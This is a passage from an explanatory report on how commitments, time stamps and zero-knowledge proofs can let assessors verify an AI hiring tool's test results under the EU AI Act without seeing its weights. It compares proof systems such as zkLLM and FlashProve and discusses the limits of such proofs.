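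A commitment to a document can also help show, for example, that a company set its error limit before it saw the results. Suppose that on 3 March 2026 the hiring company makes a fingerprint of its test plan and gets a time stamp for it from a trust service. Under EU law, a qualified electronic time stamp is presumed to show the correct date. Two years later, the company shows the plan to an official, who recomputes the fingerprint. If it matches the time-stamped one, the company had set its limit of 0.5% by 3 March 2026, and nobody outside the company had to read the plan before the official asked for it.

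If the file contains little more than a number, a rival could compute the fingerprints of likely limits until one matched, so the company should add a long random number to the file before fingerprinting it. The official also needs the company to send the fingerprint to the authority or a notified body before the test. Otherwise, the company could time-stamp ten plans with ten different limits and produce only the convenient one.

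### A zero-knowledge proof, from commitment to verification

A commitment shows which model the company means, but not that the model scored what the company says it did. A zero-knowledge proof shows this without revealing the weights. For the hiring tool, it could work as follows:

1. **Commitment.** The company publishes a commitment to the tool's weights.
2. **Test.** The assessor then sends 2,000 applications that experienced recruiters have already judged. The order matters, because a company that saw the applications first could train the tool on them.
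3. **Run.** The company runs the tool on all of them and counts four errors.
4. **Proof.** The company's software produces a proof of this statement: "The committed model, run on these 2,000 applications, wrongly downgrades four."
5. **Verification.** The assessor's software checks the proof against the commitment, the applications and the number four. It doesn't need the weights.

The proof relies on a property of polynomials, which are expressions such as 3x² + 2x + 1. The software translates the whole calculation into polynomials, two of which are identical if every step was correct and different otherwise. Two different polynomials of degree *d* (the highest power of x) agree at no more than *d* points, so the check compares them at one random point. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) draws such points from a set of about 2^124 numbers. If *d* is a million, or about 2^20, a false claim passes this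 check with a probability of at most about 2^20 / 2^124, which is 2^-104.

Real systems combine many such checks. They compute the random point from the proof, so the company can't choose a convenient one and the assessor doesn't have to be online. The software also mixes random numbers into the values it reveals to keep the weights secret.

If the proof passes, the assessor can calculate the 0.46% upper bound on the error rate from four errors in 2,000, just as the company did. The assessor doesn't need to learn which four applications the tool misjudged. Because the company sees the test applications, the assessor needs new ones for the next test.

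*Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (2024) demonstrated proofs of this kind of accuracy claim for models up to the size of medium transformers, the type of network behind language models. The method proves each answer separately, then either bundles the proofs or produces one further proof about all of them.

### Model sizes and proving times

In 2025, the state of the art was still far from handling the models that companies sell. *zkGPT*, by Qu, Sun and colleagues, worked with GPT-2, a language model from 2019. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) timed an older system, zkLLM, on a model with 7 billion parameters. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* presented FlashProve, which handles a model with 400 billion parameters. Solberg's Sable appeared the same month.

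| System | Model | Proving time | Hides the weights? |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkGPT | GPT-2 | About 22 seconds | Yes |
| zkLLM | Llama 2 (7 billion parameters) | 388 seconds | Yes |
| Sable | Qwen2.5 (32 billion) | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens | No |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick (400 billion) | About 9 seconds per 1,000 tokens | Yes |

*Anthropic's FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the only earlier proof of the Llama 4 model took 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens. FlashProve's figure comes from proving many requests together on one GPU. By default, each proof covers only one token, the one to which the model assigns the highest probability. That would be enough for a hiring tool that answers "shortlist" or "reject", but not for a long written answer.

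Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, gives figures that an assessor can use to estimate how much computing time a real test would take. The company first spends about 39 minutes committing to the weights, which covers roughly 16 million requests. If each of the 2,000 applications fills 1,024 tokens, one GPU needs about five hours to prove the answers, compared with about four minutes to run the test without proofs. The proofs come to about 38 GB, and checking them takes more than nine hours on an ordinary server processor. That is practical for a test run once per release, but proving every answer a popular product gives would take a very large amount of computing.

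Proofs that require less computation usually have a drawback. Sable's proofs are not zero-knowledge, and Solberg estimates that about 20,000 of them would leak a closed model's weights. The lighter protocol in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* lets a client check a proof in about 12 milliseconds, but each proof includes some of the model's weights.

These systems also prove claims about a slightly different model from the one companies normally run, because the proofs need exact whole numbers and companies normally use rounded decimals. Solberg reports that FlashProve's whole-number version chose a different next token from the standard version at 6.8% of positions in one set of texts and 9.4% in another. For Sable, it was about 14% on the main model. A provider would have to sell the whole-number version or show that both versions make the same decisions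 about applicants.

Song proposes checking random samples of the original calculation instead. But at the default setting, a provider could get just under half of the computation wrong and still pass. Lowering that limit to 10% means the proof requires about 6.6 times the resources. Song designed the system to catch large substitutions, such as the use of a cheaper model, so it would be a poor way to confirm an exact error count.

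Researchers are also extending proofs to training. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) reports that the proving work it covers takes about 131 seconds for a 512-token challenge on a 13-billion-parameter model, after roughly half an hour to commit to the weights. Mature versions might let a developer show that it followed a stated training procedure without publishing the procedure.

### A valid proof of the wrong test

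With all of these technical methods, a proof or signed result shows only that a particular test gave a particular result, and the test may have been the wrong one. If all four errors in the hiring test fell on applicants over 55, the proof would still be valid, but the tool might discriminate. The same is true if the test contained only applications for retail jobs, or if the recruiters who judged them shared the tool's bias.

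A proof also can't show that the process behind the model was sound. Human reviewers are supposed to catch three quarters of the tool's errors, but no calculation inside the model can show whether they open the low-ranked applications. In the cyberattack example, a proof could confirm that the model broke into 9 of 200 networks, but someone would still have to judge whether those networks resemble a hospital's and whether the testers tried hard enough. Better access alone doesn't answer these questions either, as the title of Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) suggests.

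The software can be wrong as well. FlashProve's developers used a computer-checked proof to show that their protocol is secure, but Pogorelec notes that they don't promise that the paper, the formal version and the running code all match. An authority that relied on such a system would need someone who could review it, and fewer people can do that than can read a test report.

### What the Act's access rules would accept

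The Act's access articles mention neither enclaves nor zero-knowledge proofs, so their legal weight is open to interpretation. The organisational methods have a clearer legal basis, because the existing powers include inspections, remote access and independent experts. An agreement between a company and its own evaluator doesn't limit these powers.

Technical methods are most likely to help where the law makes deeper access a last resort. An official may ask for a high-risk system's source code only after other checks have been exhausted or have proved insufficient. A signed result from an enclave on questions the official chose could be one of those checks. A provider could also argue under Article 78(2) that an authority doesn't strictly need the weights if it can get its answer from a proof. That argument works for a narrow question such as an error rate, but not when the official wants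 to know why the tool penalises career breaks.

No proof can replace the documents that the Act and the Code require, and a notified body or the Commission may still insist on its own tests. A provider should therefore offer a technical method as an addition:

> You asked whether version 3.2 disadvantages applicants with career breaks. We enclose the test plan, the full report and the time-stamped fingerprint of the plan. If you would like to test the system on your own applications without showing them to us, we can run the test in an enclave that both sides have checked. The result will carry the fingerprint of the version on sale. If you still have questions after that, our engineers can explain the ranking model at our office.
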